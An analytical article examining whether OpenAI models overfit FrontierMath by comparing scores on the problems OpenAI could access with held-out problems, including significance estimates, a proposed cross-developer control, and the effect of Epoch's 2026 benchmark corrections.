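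Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the split for GPT-5.2 Pro and finds "no evidence of over-fitting." That is correct, since the gap is in the opposite direction from what overfitting would produce. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI reported that neither difference was statistically significant, but the Tier 4 result is borderline. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while a simpler test that is less reliable for small counts gives 0.03.

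### The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3

GPT-5.4 Pro's result on Tiers 1–3 is the only one of the four that points towards overfitting. Its standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly −5 to +25 points. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage at all and with an advantage of 20 points. Epoch would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if it was about 21 points or more.

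The difficulty of the problems could also explain much of the gap. If Epoch drew the held-out problems only from those it added after November 2024, as its wording suggests, about 62% of them should be Tier 3 problems, compared with about 35% of the accessible ones. Models solve fewer problems in higher tiers. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro solved 60% of Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems and 35% of Tier 3 problems. These rates are invented but fit its overall score of 50%. Even without overfitting, the model would then solve about 51% of the accessible problems and 44% of the held-out ones, a gap of 7 points.

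Epoch could check this by publishing the split for each tier separately. If the gap persisted within tiers, the mix of tiers could not be the cause.

### Why the Tier 4 gaps may hide overfitting

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, 10 of them in the held-out set. If the 15 were scattered at random, 10 or more would fall in the held-out set about 2% of the time. Including equally unlikely splits in the other direction raises the probability to just under 3%. This is some evidence that the held-out problems are easier for language models, but it isn't strong, because the chance that at least one of four independent splits would be this uneven is about 10%, and this is one of four splits compared.

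Like the o3 and o4-mini results, the three Tier 4 results are not independent, so their agreement adds little evidence. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, all models together had solved only 20 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 all come from those 20, so the two models share at least 13 solved problems. The held-out set could contain more of the solvable problems even if Epoch chose it at random, because 48 problems are too few for a random draw to balance the sets reliably. Some Tier 4 problems were also easier than their authors intended. GPT-5.2 Pro solved two of mathematician Jay Pantone's problems with numerical shortcuts he had not planned for. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have bypassed much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. If one set had a few more such problems than the other, there would be a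 noticeable gap between the scores.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI removed material resembling the benchmark's problems from its training data to keep the benchmark clean. It could do this thoroughly only for the Tier 4 problems it had access to, which might have made its models slightly worse at them. But this probably would not explain a 30-point gap.

If the held-out problems are easier, the raw comparison is biased against finding overfitting. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 accessible problems. If it had solved three of those from memory, it would have solved only 2 of 28, or 7%, without them, and overfitting would account for more than half of its accessible score. Epoch would still have published the same figures, 18% on the accessible problems and 50% on the held-out ones, and would have had the same reason to see no evidence of overfitting.

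### Other developers' models as a control

Testing models from other developers could show how much of the gap comes from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Because OpenAI's access is exclusive, Google and Anthropic should not have the solutions to either set. If their models also do better on the held-out problems, those problems are probably easier. Subtracting their gap from the OpenAI model's gap gives an estimate of the advantage OpenAI gained from its access.

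The following numbers are invented:

| | Accessible (28 problems) | Held-out (20 problems) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 9 solved (32%) | 10 solved (50%) | −18 points |
| Another developer's model | 4 solved (14%) | 10 solved (50%) | −36 points |

The OpenAI model scores 18 points lower on the accessible problems than on the rest, so its scores alone show no sign of overfitting. But the other model's drop is 36 points. The OpenAI model's drop is 18 points smaller, equivalent to about five problems, and overfitting could account for that difference.

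Even this result could easily be due to chance. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 18 points would be about 38 points. The margin is smaller if the models solve mostly the same problems, because the luck of which problems are in each set then affects both models and largely cancels out. If the OpenAI model solved all four of the accessible problems that the other model solved, and eight of the ten held-out ones, the margin would be about 24 points, so 18 points would still not be significant. The method removes a bias but can't make up for the small number of problems. It would work better on Tiers 1–3, which have more problems.

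The control model should also have an overall score similar to the OpenAI model's, because a model that solves almost none of the problems, or almost all of them, can't show much of a gap. Both models should have the same tools. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system with web search, had solved 14 problems in Tiers 1–3 that no other system had solved in any run. If problems that are easier with web search were more common in one set, comparing a model that can search with one that can't would produce a false sign of overfitting. Using models from several developers would also reduce the risk that one model's strengths in certain fields of mathematics distort the result.

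Epoch already has suitable runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved only one fewer Tier 4 problem than GPT-5 Pro did in a single run. Epoch AI reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and 38% on Tiers 1–3. But these are overall scores, and Epoch doesn't seem to have published a split for any Gemini or Claude model. It could publish one without revealing any problems, since the comparison needs only two totals per model.

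### The June 2026 correction

All of these comparisons used version 1 of the benchmark, which had far more errors than Epoch knew at the time. In October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch then screened the problems with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and mathematicians checked them one by one.

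Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June 2026, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 accounts for 12 of the corrections and 7 of the removals. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. These counts include the 12 public problems.

The errors make the earlier comparisons less informative, because a problem with a wrong answer key is a poor measure of a model's ability. If the errors were spread evenly, about 22 of the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 had one.

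An uneven split of flawed problems between the accessible and held-out sets could also have created or hidden a gap. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 Pro might have solved 86% of the sound problems and received no credit for any flawed one. If 40% of the accessible problems and 52% of the held-out ones were flawed, its 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 would then appear without any overfitting. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between the shares of flawed problems about one time in ten.

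Epoch could redo part of the comparison without rerunning the old models. When it found the fault in its grading program in January 2026, it regraded the models' existing answers. It could do the same for every problem where only the answer key or the grading program was wrong. It would need to rerun the models on problems with faulty statements, because the models answered a different question from the corrected one.

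The review may also have weakened the separation between the sets. It covered the whole benchmark, and to check a solution with GPT-5.5, Epoch would have had to show it to an OpenAI model. It is unclear whether Epoch gave the model the held-out solutions, or what safeguards it used. If Epoch did share them, later comparisons would depend partly on OpenAI not having kept or used them.

### Scores on version 2

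In June 2026 Epoch AI ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on the corrected benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic didn't have OpenAI's access to the benchmark, so this result makes high scores for OpenAI's models of that period easier to believe, though those models may still have benefited from the access.

By September 2026, the Tier 4 scores were 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as henry reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds Astra's score to 98%. Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that models had solved every problem in it at least once.

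That last problem was another of Pantone's. He said that Astra's solution was close to his own, unlike the numerical shortcuts that AI models had used before. It is unclear whether the problem was in the set that OpenAI had. The similarity is a good sign if it wasn't, but otherwise it could also mean that Astra had learned Pantone's solution.

Epoch does not seem to have published a split for any model on version 2. Its list of its work on the subject, *AI in math*, includes no such analysis among its 2026 entries. For Tier 4, though, Astra's overall score nearly determines the split. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems, and a score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of them, so Astra failed at most one held-out problem. Even if all seven problems that Epoch removed were held-out ones, 13 held-out problems would remain, and Astra would have solved at least 12 of them, or 92%.

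If the held-out problems stayed secret, then OpenAI's access to the other 28 can't have raised Astra's Tier 4 score much. But a model this strong would score almost the same on both sets even if OpenAI had trained it on every accessible solution, so its result isn't evidence of how OpenAI used the problems.

A split on Tiers 1–3 would be more useful. For a model that scores about 90% there, the 95% margin on the gap would be about 9 points, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 Pro, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Using the corrected problems would also remove much of the noise that errors added to the earlier comparisons.
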